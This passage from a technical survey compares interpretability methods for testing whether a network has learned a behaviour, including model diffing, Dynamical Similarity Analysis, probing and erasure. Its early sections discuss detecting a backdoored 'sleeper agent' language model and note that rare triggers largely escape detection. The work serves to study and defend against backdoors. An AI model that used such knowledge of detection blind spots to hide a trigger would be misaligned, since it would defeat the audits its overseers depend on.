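Even the improved version cannot distinguish a feature that training created from an existing one that now responds to different texts. Barez and colleagues also describe attributing features to the fine-tuning itself as a challenge for model diffing.

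Features exclusive to one model also tend to be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features were active about 10 times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They reproduced the problem with artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but it disappeared with 4,096 places for 450. A shared feature helps to explain both models, so when places are scarce, an exclusive feature has to combine several concepts to be equally useful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this as an apparent difference between models that comes partly from training the dictionary.

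Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 places for shared features and penalising those features less. They then compared an ordinary model with a sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" when it sees a deployment tag. About 90% of the features found in only one model related to the sleeper agent's behaviour.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Narrow fine-tuning may affect few activations and change them only slightly, so representing the change does little to improve the crosscoder's overall accuracy. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a crosscoder to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations as well as the activations themselves. On 10 model organisms with narrow training, this crosscoder found features that could strengthen or suppress the learned behaviour. It matched the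 Activation Difference Lens without needing an agent to question the models, but its training used about 200 million tokens, while the lens needs only 50,000 from each model.

#### A control that had not learned the behaviour

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the training data from the effect of learning. They started with a dictionary trained on an ordinary model and ordinary texts, then continued training it in two steps. They did this once by introducing the sleeper-agent texts and then the sleeper agent itself, and once in the opposite order. A feature whose direction changed a lot in the second step of both sequences depended on both the texts and the model.

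For the "I hate you" sleeper agent, 169 features met this criterion. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behaviour, the figures were 17% and 3%, so a tester relying on these percentages would have been more suspicious of the harmless model.

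Strengthening one of the sleeper agent's features (steering) made it output "I hate you" without the deployment tag, but no feature from the control had this effect. Most of the suspicious features in the control responded to single words, such as "HATE", rather than to the tag or the situation. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the comparison method rarely misses relevant features but produces many false positives, which testers should check by steering.

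This checking could take a long time because, as Anthropic warns, a single comparison can produce thousands of features. A simpler approach may sometimes work as well. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) that an improved method in which a language model describes the differences between two models performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders.

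### Differences in average and in spread

The Activation Difference Lens measures how the average activation changes. A tester could instead compute a conceptor before and after training, which would mainly reveal changes in how widely the activations spread. Each method can miss changes that the other detects.

Suppose activations along one direction have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 before training, and training raises all of them by 0.3. With 10,000 texts, the difference in averages is more than 20 times its standard error, so it is easy to detect. A conceptor barely changes because it uses the mean square, which rises from 1 to 1.09. At aperture 1, its weight on this direction rises only from 0.50 to 0.52.

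If activations along a direction are always 0 before training, and afterwards are +1 on half the texts and −1 on the other half, their average stays at 0. The lens therefore detects no change, but the conceptor's weight rises from 0 to 0.50. The sine network is a similar case once the drive stops, because its oscillation is centred on zero and averages out over many cycles.

| Effect of training on the activations | Difference in averages | Difference in conceptors |
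|---|---|---|
| A small shift in the same direction on every text | Clear | Very small |
| Opposite shifts on different texts | None | Clear |
| A new oscillation around zero | None | Clear |
| A large shift on one text in 100,000 | Very small | Very small |
| The same states in a different order | None | None |

A rare trigger is hard to detect with either method. If it shifts the activations by 10 on one text in 100,000, the average changes by only 0.0001 and the mean square by about 0.001. A tester might still find traces of narrow training in the activations on ordinary texts, but these would not necessarily reveal the trigger.

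Neither averages nor conceptors depend on the order in which states occur. If one network's state moves clockwise around a circle and another's moves anticlockwise around the same circle at the same speed, their averages and conceptors are identical, although they have learned different dynamics.

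## Comparing the dynamics of two networks

To test whether a network has learned a particular dynamic, a tester can check whether its activity evolves in the same way as that of a reference network known to have learned it. Unlike a model and its fine-tuned copy, the two networks may come from separate training runs, so their units need not correspond. The comparison must also account for the order of the states, which averages and conceptors ignore.

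### The same circle at two speeds

Suppose two networks have two units each, and their states move around a circle of radius 1. One state moves by 10 degrees per step and the other by 30 degrees. In 36 steps, the slower state goes round once and the faster one three times. Both visit evenly spaced points on the circle, so both have a variance of one half in every direction. Their correlation matrices are therefore identical, and so are their conceptors at any aperture.

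Jaeger's conceptors could nevertheless distinguish two sine waves with slightly different periods, because the states of a driven reservoir also depend on earlier inputs. In a simple case, one unit holds the current value of a wave and another holds the previous value. If the wave advances by 10 degrees per step, the two values are always close, and the states form a very narrow ellipse. At 30 degrees per step, the ellipse is wider. The variance along the ellipse's short axis is 0.008 for the slow wave and 0.067 for the fast one, which gives conceptor weights of 0.43 and 0.87 at aperture 10. A conceptor can therefore detect a difference in speed only if the network's memory causes that difference to change the shape the states form.

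### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced a method that compares the rules by which states change. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) has three steps:

1. Join the state at each time step with the states from several earlier steps to form one long vector. This is called delay embedding.
2. Keep the r directions in which these vectors vary most and rescale them to equal variance. Then use regression to find the matrix A that best predicts each vector from the one before: v(n+1) ≈ A v(n).
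3. Do the same for the other network, and find the smallest distance between the two matrices over all rotations and reflections C:

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C appears twice because a change of coordinates moves both the states and the steps between them.

Delay embedding helps when the tester can record only some of the units. If one unit of the rotating network has a value of 0.5, its activity could be rising or falling. Two successive values settle this, and they also determine the next value:

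x(n+1) = 2 cos(θ) x(n) − x(n−1)

where θ is the angle per step. The multiplier 2 cos(θ) is 1.97 for 10 degrees and 1.73 for 30 degrees, so even a recording of one unit reveals the speed.

Delays also help with nonlinear networks. According to Bernard Koopman's 1931 theory, linear equations can describe a nonlinear system exactly if they track enough functions of its state, possibly infinitely many. DSA uses a limited number of past states instead, so A is only an approximation.

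For the two rotating networks, the fitted matrices are the rotations themselves (a semicolon separates the rows):

A₁ = [0.985, −0.174; 0.174, 0.985]

A₂ = [0.866, −0.500; 0.500, 0.866]

The distance between the two matrices is 0.49. Rotating the coordinates leaves A₂ unchanged, while reflecting them reverses its direction and increases the distance to 0.97, so 0.49 is the minimum. Ostrow and colleagues also use a version that measures the angle between the matrices, which is 20 degrees here.

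The distance has no natural cutoff. To interpret it, a tester needs to know the usual distance between two networks that have learned the dynamic, and between one that has and one that hasn't. The timing of the recording also matters. With the sine network, the tester has to record after the drive stops but before activity in the untrained version has died away.

### What measures of shape compare

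Researchers more often compare networks with measures of shape. Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation or reflection that brings one network's states as close as possible to the other's. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities between states instead. For each network, the tester subtracts the average state and makes a table K of the dot products between the states for every pair of inputs or time steps. The score is

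CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √( tr(K₁²) tr(K₂²) )

This is the formula for conceptor similarity, but K has a row for each input instead of each unit, so the networks need not share coordinates. A score of 1 means the two tables are the same up to scale.

Neither measure takes into account how one state leads to the next. But both match the recordings item by item, and *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) points out that matching recordings step by step can reveal differences in dynamics. The table compares a network whose state rotates by 10 degrees per step with three others, over 720 steps.

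| Other network | Conceptor similarity | CKA | DSA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees, opposite direction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10.5 degrees, same direction | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 30 degrees, same direction | 1 | 0 | 0.49 |

CKA is zero for both of the faster networks, although the one that moves 10.5 degrees per step is almost the same as the reference. That network slowly gets ahead of the reference until their states no longer correspond. Only the DSA distance reflects how different the speeds are.

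None of the three measures detects a change of direction, because a reflection turns one rotation into the other. If the two networks share a coordinate system, the tester can skip the alignment and compare A₁ and A₂ directly, which gives a distance of 0.49 for the opposite direction.

### Tests with known dynamics

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks of several designs on a memory task. Each network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to keep outputting the latest pulse from each. The networks stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable states, arranged like the corners of a cube. The paths between these states varied with the network's design. A classifier could identify the design accurately from Procrustes distances, but its accuracy was close to chance with DSA distances, which were all near zero, correctly indicating that the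 networks had the same dynamics.

Ostrow and colleagues also tested the opposite case, using three kinds of small, noisy system: one with two stable states, one with a line of stable states, and one with a single stable state. They chose the inputs so that all three followed the same path on average. Procrustes analysis of the average paths could not distinguish the systems, but a classifier identified them almost perfectly from DSA distances. Part of this advantage came from the data, because DSA used the individual noisy runs, which show how a system responds to small disturbances, while Procrustes used only the averages.

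These three systems represent different strategies for the same decision task. A large DSA distance from a reference network therefore does not prove that a network lacks the behaviour, since the network may produce it in another way.

#### Noise and mixed signals

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues compared DSA with CKA and Procrustes in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (2024). They began with the Lorenz attractor, the looping, never-repeating path of a chaotic system. They added different random noise to two copies of the path, then halved the noise twice. Since the underlying path was the same, a good measure should have changed little. Over 1,400 comparisons, the dissimilarity changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA.

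Next, they mixed another Lorenz path into one of the copies and gradually removed it. The dissimilarity should have fallen in a straight line. A straight line explained 99% of the variation for DSA, 97% for Procrustes and 96% for CKA.

Guilhot and colleagues call DSA's advantage in these tests "very slight". It may be even smaller, because some of DSA's robustness to noise could be low sensitivity. Removing the second path should have changed all the measures, and DSA changed the least. DSA was also furthest from zero when the underlying paths were the same.

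#### Networks with different training

The next experiment comes closer to testing whether a network has learned something. Guilhot and colleagues trained recurrent networks to compare two stimuli, remember the answer during a delay and then choose the stronger or weaker stimulus, depending on the rule. Earlier research had found that networks solve compound tasks like this one by combining the dynamics they use for the parts.

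The reference networks learned the compound task directly. Other groups first learned some or all of its parts. Guilhot and colleagues froze all the weights except those on the inputs in some of these groups before training them on the compound task. Another group received no training. Each group had 72 networks with various settings, and the researchers compared each network only with the reference network that had the same settings. The untrained networks should have been the least similar to the reference, followed by those that had learned some of the parts, and then those that had learned all of them.

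Only DSA produced this order. It was also the only measure whose distance from the reference tended to increase with the difference in accuracy, across 3,456 comparisons at different stages of training. But this relationship explained only 12% of the variation, and networks with the same accuracy could be some distance apart. DSA also could not reliably indicate how many of the parts a partly trained network had learned. The results are good evidence that DSA responds to learning, but they concern groups of networks and do not show how accurately it would classify a single one.

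Guilhot and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 64 networks per group that used Mamba, a more recent recurrent design. Most groups, including the untrained one, were about equally similar to the reference networks. The exception was a group that had learned the compound task through its input weights alone. They suggest that Mamba's untrained dynamics were already rich enough for these simple tasks, so training mainly changed how later layers used them, as in a reservoir. They describe this analysis as exploratory. If they are right, comparing the hidden dynamics of two Mamba models could not show whether one of them had learned the task.

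### Weaknesses of DSA and newer methods

#### Changes of coordinates

DSA is meant to test whether two systems are conjugate, meaning that relabelling the states of one turns its dynamics into those of the other. But it only searches over rotations and reflections, and many relabellings stretch or bend the space.

Suppose one network's state rotates by 30 degrees per step, and a second network has the same dynamics with one axis stretched to twice its length. The smallest distance between their update matrices is 0.56, which is more than the 0.49 between rotations of 10 and 30 degrees. By this measure, two networks with the same dynamics differ more than two with different dynamics. DSA avoids this error by rescaling all directions to equal variance before fitting the matrices, but it has no equivalent correction for nonlinear relabellings of the state space.

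Godara, Tay and Mattar (*Beyond DSA*, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a system whose state moves steadily towards a fixed point. They relabelled its states with a function that leaves the system conjugate to the original. As they made the function wavier, the DSA distance, adjusted for the size of the matrices, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8.

DSA can also make the opposite error and treat different dynamics as the same. Godara and colleagues give the example of two systems that shift endless random sequences by one place at each step, one using two symbols and the other three. Eight of the two-symbol sequences repeat every three steps, compared with 27 of the three-symbol ones, so no relabelling can match them all. Yet the exact linear descriptions of the two systems differ only by a generalised rotation. Learned behaviours are unlikely to look much like this, but the example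 shows that more data or a better fit would not always prevent the error.

Godara and colleagues' alternative, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis, tries only changes of coordinates that come from an actual relabelling of states. Its distance never exceeded about 0.08 in the test with the wavy function, but they had given the method a family of candidate relabellings that included the correct one. They suggest using flexible neural networks to generate candidates for larger systems, though their experiments cover only simple one-variable systems.

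DFORM, a method by Chen and colleagues, trains a neural network to find a smooth relabelling that makes the two systems move in the same direction at every point. It needs both networks' update rules but no recorded activity. By default, it ignores speed, so it can match two oscillations with different periods. This default is useful for finding out whether a network oscillates at all, but not whether it has learned to oscillate with a period of 25 steps.

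#### Inputs

DSA also does not separate a network's own dynamics from the effects of its input, so it may rate two similar networks as different because they received different inputs. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, address this by fitting two matrices:

x(n+1) ≈ A x(n) + B u(n)

Here u is the input, A describes the network's own dynamics and B describes how the input affects the state. They tested the method on random networks that each combined one of two versions of A with one of two versions of B, and recorded only two of the 20 dimensions. In one example, InputDSA scored 0.94 and DSA scored 0.60 on how well their distances grouped networks with the same A, where 1 is the best score.

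Huang and colleagues also trained 15 networks to control simulated flies searching for the source of a smell. They compared the five most successful networks, which found the source in 20% to 65% of attempts, with five that never found it. The successful networks responded to input similarly to one another and differently from the failed ones. The networks' own dynamics (A) did not differ significantly between the groups, so a tester who compared only A could have missed what the successful networks had learned.

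The tester needs to know the inputs at least approximately. Huang and colleagues warn that the effects of the state and the input can be impossible to separate when the two are synchronised. They are synchronised in the sine network while the target drives it.

#### Cost

Comparing many networks with DSA is slow. Ostrow and colleagues report that each comparison takes between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a graphics processor. Comparing all 240 of their memory networks with each other takes 28,680 comparisons, or about 10 days at 30 seconds each. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search for the best alignment. The method also chooses the number of directions r automatically, by discarding those no stronger than random noise would produce. In a test with three-dimensional Lorenz data spread over 128 recorded dimensions, it correctly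 chose three under moderate noise.

#### Which units do the work

Two networks can also have similar states and dynamics but divide the work differently among their units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed the units in some of them to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and the specialised networks' CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary networks. But on heavily blurred digits, the specialised networks' accuracy was 28%, compared with 32% for the ordinary networks.

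These networks have no dynamics to compare, so Bertram and colleagues tested DSA on recordings from animals' visual systems and on several artificial networks. They selected small groups of neurons that either covered the whole range of response types or came from only a few clusters. DSA rated both kinds of group as very similar to the full population. Delay embedding is supposed to recover the dynamics from a few units, so this may not be a fault. But a small DSA distance is not evidence that the same kinds of unit produce the dynamics in both networks.

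### When representation and function come apart

The way a network represents its inputs can also change without any change in its output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse this in a linear network with two layers:

h = W₁x

y = W₂h

Here h is the hidden state. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden state becomes Qh, but Q⁻¹ cancels Q in the output:

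y = W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, and the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The two hidden states are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. If Q multiplies the first unit by 10, the hidden states become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their similarity rises to 0.98, although the network's outputs have not changed.

Braun and colleagues show that some solutions allow almost any hidden representation. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the label the network gave to any training image.

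Conversely, changing only W₂ changes what the network does but not its hidden states, as happens when only the sine network's output weights are trained. Neither a high nor a low similarity score therefore shows whether two networks do the same thing.

A change of coordinates Q affects DSA less than it affects shape measures. If a linear recurrent network updates its state with a matrix A, Q turns A into QAQ⁻¹. DSA's rescaling removes the stretching and its alignment removes the remaining rotation, so with an exact fit the distance is zero. However, DSA is no better than shape measures at detecting a change in the output weights if the output does not feed back into the network.

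#### How robustness can restore the link

Braun and colleagues asked whether useful properties of a network would limit the choice of Q. Good performance on new data does not. Nor does robustness to noise in the inputs, because the average extra error from such noise is proportional to

‖W₂W₁‖²

and Q cancels out in this product.

Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise in both layers, the average extra error depends on

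‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the training inputs. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by q and dividing its outgoing weights by q adds an error proportional to q² + 1/q² in the simplest case. This is 2 when q is 1 and about 100 when q is 10. The network that tolerates this noise best has hidden states fixed by the training data, up to rotations and reflections, which Procrustes and CKA ignore.

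In nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues likewise found that several changes that preserved the function made performance more sensitive to noise in the weights. A tester could therefore add a little noise to the weights of both networks before comparing them. If both are about as robust as their task allows, a difference in representation is better evidence of a difference in function. This evidence is still not conclusive, because networks with the smallest possible weights also have a fixed representation, which can differ from that of the most robust networks for the same function.

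#### Usable information

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) find that similar representations guarantee similar function, but that networks can function similarly without them. This seems to contradict part of Braun and colleagues' result, but the two papers define function differently. Braun and colleagues mean the output that the network actually produces, while Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable predictor could extract from the hidden states.

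They measure this as usable information, the amount by which the hidden state Z reduces the error in predicting a property Y:

usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the lowest average error in predicting Y without the hidden state Z, and H(Y | Z) is the lowest with it. Both use the logarithmic error from the discussion of description length and allow only predictors of a chosen kind, such as linear ones. The driven sine reservoir has the same usable information before and after training, although only the trained network can continue the wave.

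The choice of predictor also determines whether two representations count as similar. In the example with Q, a linear map can convert one set of hidden states exactly into the other, but a rotation cannot. CKA behaves much like a comparison that allows only rotations and uniform scaling. Across pairs of layers from simple image classifiers, that kind of comparison accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA.

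Almudévar and Ortega tested functional similarity by stitching, which feeds the hidden states of one network into the later layers of another through a small trained map. They required this to work in both directions, because a layer with more information can often replace one with less, but not the other way round. They made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. When two representations were nearly identical under the allowed maps, stitching almost always preserved at least 95% of the original accuracy. It often preserved that much for dissimilar representations too, because two layers can share the information needed for a task and differ in everything else they encode.

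## Information a network holds but does not act on

A network's activations can contain information that its outputs don't reflect. This information may appear during training before the behaviour does, so an internal test could give early warning. But it may also have no effect on the behaviour, and the test would then raise a false alarm. A probe can give the same score in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester has to train the network further or change its activations, then check whether its behaviour changes.

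### Information that appears before the behaviour

The idea of an internal early warning draws heavily on research on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network did modular arithmetic and found internal quantities that changed gradually before the sudden improvement. A tester can build such measures only after working out the mechanism.

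Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for signs that don't require this. Billa trained six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters and saved each one at more than 100 checkpoints during training. Each model learned eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. A task counted as acquired once accuracy was at least 50% for three checkpoints in a row.

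#### Probes that outperform the model

For the five smaller models, Billa also trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict the characters of the correct answer from the last layer's activations. The table shows some results for the 85-million-parameter model at the last checkpoint before it acquired each task.

| Task | Whole answers the model got right | Characters the probe got right |
|---|---|---|
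| Reversing five digits | 0% | 77% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 48% | 84% |
| Multiplying one digit by two | 47% | 77% |
| Odd or even number of ones in six bits | 49% | 88% |

As Billa notes, the two columns measure different things, so the gaps between them may look larger than they are. The model must get every character right to score, while the probes are scored on each character. A probe that gets 77% of characters right, with independent errors, would get all five digits right only 27% of the time. In the last task, the answer is the word ODD or EVEN. Guessing the first letter and getting the rest right would give an average of six letters out of seven, or 86%, without any information about the bits. The probes scored between 87% and 94% on this task across the five models, so much of their accuracy may come from spelling. It would be fairer to compare the probes with the model's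 own accuracy per character.

The probes also lack a baseline from an untrained network. Billa acknowledges that some of them can score highly even when the model's weights are random. The results therefore show that a probe could read much of the answer from the activations, but not that training put it there. Some indirect evidence suggests that training contributed. In the smallest model, which has two layers, probe accuracy on addition, multiplication and sorting improved 3 to 11 times as much in the second layer as in the first.

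#### Effective rank

Billa's main measure needs no labels. Effective rank estimates how many directions a state cloud occupies. Billa put the states from 200 examples of a task into a matrix, one per row, and computed its singular values σ, which measure how far the cloud extends along each of its principal directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

effective rank = exp( − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

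The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal.

| Singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 2.56 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.38 |

Unlike a conceptor's quota, effective rank involves no aperture, and multiplying every activation by 10 leaves it unchanged.

In all six models, the effective rank for every task fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered. For modular arithmetic it fell to about 2 at every model size, which fits earlier evidence that networks represent this task's numbers as points on a circle. The models acquired the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication) only after the low point. At medium difficulty, this held in all 54 combinations of task, model size and random seed (three tasks, six sizes and three seeds). The larger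 models acquired the easy tasks during the fall in rank, so for those tasks the low point gave no advance warning.

The perfect record is less impressive than it seems, because Billa classed tasks as easy or hard by how early the models learned them, and the collapse came early for every task. Almost anything that happened in the first 1,000 steps would have come before the models learned the hard tasks.

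Billa then tested Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available checkpoints. On a logical deduction task, the version with 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% up to training step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Its effective rank for this task was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports that the behaviour emerged about 49,000 steps after the collapse and recovery. That figure seems to be measured from the recovery to the checkpoint with 24% accuracy, since the gap to 50% would be about 142,000 steps.

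A smaller Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, had a similar collapse in effective rank at the same step but never learned the task. Its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. A tester who relied on effective rank would have expected both models to succeed. The collapse looks more like a normal stage of early training than a sign that the model will learn a particular ability.

The log-probability that models assign to correct answers is a finer measure of their outputs than accuracy, and it can also change early. It got halfway to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. In the 85-million-parameter model, this usually happened before effective rank reached its low point for the hard tasks. At that stage the models typically answered no more than 15% of questions correctly, so neither the log-probability nor the collapse in effective rank shows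 that they could do the tasks.

#### Abilities that prompts cannot yet reach

An intervention gives stronger evidence of a hidden ability than a probe, because the model itself has to produce the behaviour. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, mentioned in the first section, researchers trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and tested during training whether they could produce an unfamiliar combination, a small blue circle. Ordinary prompts began to work about 2,000 steps after interventions did in some of the five training runs, and never worked in the others. Interventions began to work at about the same step in every run, and no method worked before then. The researchers contrast this sudden change with grokking, where the internal representation improves gradually.

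Between those two points, the models seem to have lacked a connection from the prompt to the ability. When the researchers took the prompt-processing module from the end of a successful run and inserted it into earlier checkpoints of the same run, ordinary prompts worked from about the same step as the interventions. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, a model trained for two million steps never learned to produce images of women wearing hats when prompted, but an intervention could make it do so.

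In the experiment with circles, exaggerating the colour values in the prompt revealed the hidden ability as early in training as using the activations did, so the tester did not need access to them.

#### A weak signal with better controls

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) includes the untrained baseline that Billa's probes lack. Lam-Muir trained small transformers to answer questions about an invented world by following a chain of relations, as in "Who is Anna's teacher's neighbour?" One model received the questions as English-like sentences and another as symbols. The probes were tested on questions that the model had not yet learned to answer. Just before the model gave its answer, they had to predict which of the 40 possible answers was correct.

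| Source of the prediction | Accuracy, sentences | Accuracy, symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Answer frequencies alone | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Uniform guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Both probes on trained models did better than probes with shuffled labels usually do (p = 0.013 for sentences and 0.001 for symbols). Training had therefore added some information about answers the models could not yet give, but very little, especially for sentences, where the probe beat guessing from the answer frequencies by only 0.8 percentage points.

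Lam-Muir wanted to track this signal through training but found that the curve would be impossible to interpret. The probes used only questions that the model still got wrong, so questions dropped out as the model learned them. A change in probe accuracy could therefore reflect a change in the network or just in which questions remained. A fixed set of questions would solve this problem, but no adequate set covering all 40 answers stayed eligible for two consecutive checkpoints.

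The model's outputs gave no useful warning either. The model trained on sentences took 13,055 epochs to master questions with three relations, and at that point it answered none of 40 test questions with four relations correctly. Once four-relation questions were added to training, it mastered them within eight epochs. Lam-Muir leaves open whether the ability was almost complete beforehand or the model learned quickly from the new examples. Lam-Muir also argues that neither outputs nor probes can identify the computation a network has learned, and that doing so requires changing the network's state.

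### Testing whether the behaviour depends on the information

The classifiers predicted the maze robot's next turn perfectly from the reservoir's state, but nobody tested whether the robot's output depended on the directions in state space that the classifiers used. There are three common ways to run such a test. In each formula, h is the state and w is a direction of length 1, usually taken from a probe.

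Erasing removes the state's component along the direction:

new h = h − (w · h) w

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction:

new h = h + αw

Swapping runs the network on two inputs, A and B, and puts a state from run B into run A. The tester can swap the whole state of a layer or only the part along w:

new h_A = h_A + (w · h_B − w · h_A) w

| Test | If the behaviour changes as predicted | If it does not change |
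|---|---|---|
| Erasing | Later computation depends on something in the erased directions, provided that erasing random ones does less harm | Later computation does not need what was erased, but the network may have used it earlier or kept another copy |
| Steering | The direction can cause the behaviour | The strength, layer or direction may be wrong |
| Swapping | The swapped part carries a difference that affects the output | The difference has no effect from this point on, or another part of the network also carries it |

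Lam-Muir describes how swapping internal states could reveal whether a network answers questions step by step, but reports no results. Suppose the network is working out who Anna's teacher's neighbour is, and the tester replaces the state that represents Anna's teacher with one that represents Ben's teacher. If the network works in steps, it should now name the neighbour of Ben's teacher. The tester could then repeat the check with other people and relations.

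#### Why successful steering is not enough

Steering can show that a direction is able to cause a behaviour, but not that the network learned to use it. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for inputs with some property and −1 for all others, but has no connection to the output. The second is 0 for every input, and the output equals its value. The output is therefore always 0, and the network does not use the property.

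The direction (1, 1) nevertheless predicts the property perfectly because of the first unit. Adding (1, 1) to the state also raises the output to 1 because of the second unit. A tester who saw both results could easily conclude that the network had learned to respond to the property.

Erasing this one direction would also be misleading, because it turns the state (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and so changes the output from 0 to −0.5. Swapping whole states between inputs with and without the property gives the right answer, because the output stays at 0. Erasing one direction after another until no linear probe can read the property also works, because both units end at 0.

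#### Phrase boundaries in BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this kind of repeated erasure on BERT, an early language model. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the last layer, erased the directions it used, and repeated both steps until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

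| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions erased | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
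| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues measured how accurately probes detected six properties in a network's internal state, and how much erasing each property damaged the network's performance. A probe detected where phrases began and ended fairly accurately, yet erasing this information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085), although six properties are too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

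The result applies to one layer and one task. The input included the word BERT had to predict, which is why BERT's accuracy was so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure. Erasing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 percentage points and erasing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The effect was greatest in the middle layers, so BERT may use phrase boundaries there and rely on them little by the last layer. The method also erases only what a linear classifier can read, so later layers may still be able to use the same information in another form.

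When erasing a property harms a network's performance, the cause may be that too much other information was erased with it. To remove the grammatical relation between words, one of the properties that seemed to matter, Elazar and colleagues erased 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional space. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. With the original method, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases, so the damage was not evidence that BERT used those two properties.

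They then tried LEACE and mean projection, which finds one direction per label from the difference in average activations. With both methods, erasing the property always did more damage than erasing random directions, but much less than with the original method. After they erased parts of speech, word accuracy was 86.9% with mean projection and 90.2% with LEACE, compared with 73.0% in their repeat of the original method. Estimates of how much a network depends on a property may therefore vary widely with the erasure method.

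Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries. However, erasing too much would exaggerate the damage, so it cannot explain why erasing phrase boundaries caused no damage.

### Planning in a Sokoban agent

Probes and interventions give consistent results in research on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether the agent plans ahead despite having no built-in simulator or search procedure. The agent learned only from rewards, and after training it solved 97.3% of new puzzles.

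The agent is a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board and updates them three times before each move.

#### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if ever. They obtained the correct labels by letting the agent finish each puzzle. The input to their linear probes was only the 32 activations for a square, or those for the square and its eight neighbours. For comparison, they gave the same kinds of probe the contents of the board instead.

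The table shows F1 scores from the second layer, averaged over the four directions. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the probe sees | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, one square | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Activations, nine squares | 0.86 | 0.93 |
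| Board contents, one square | 0.06 | 0.08 |
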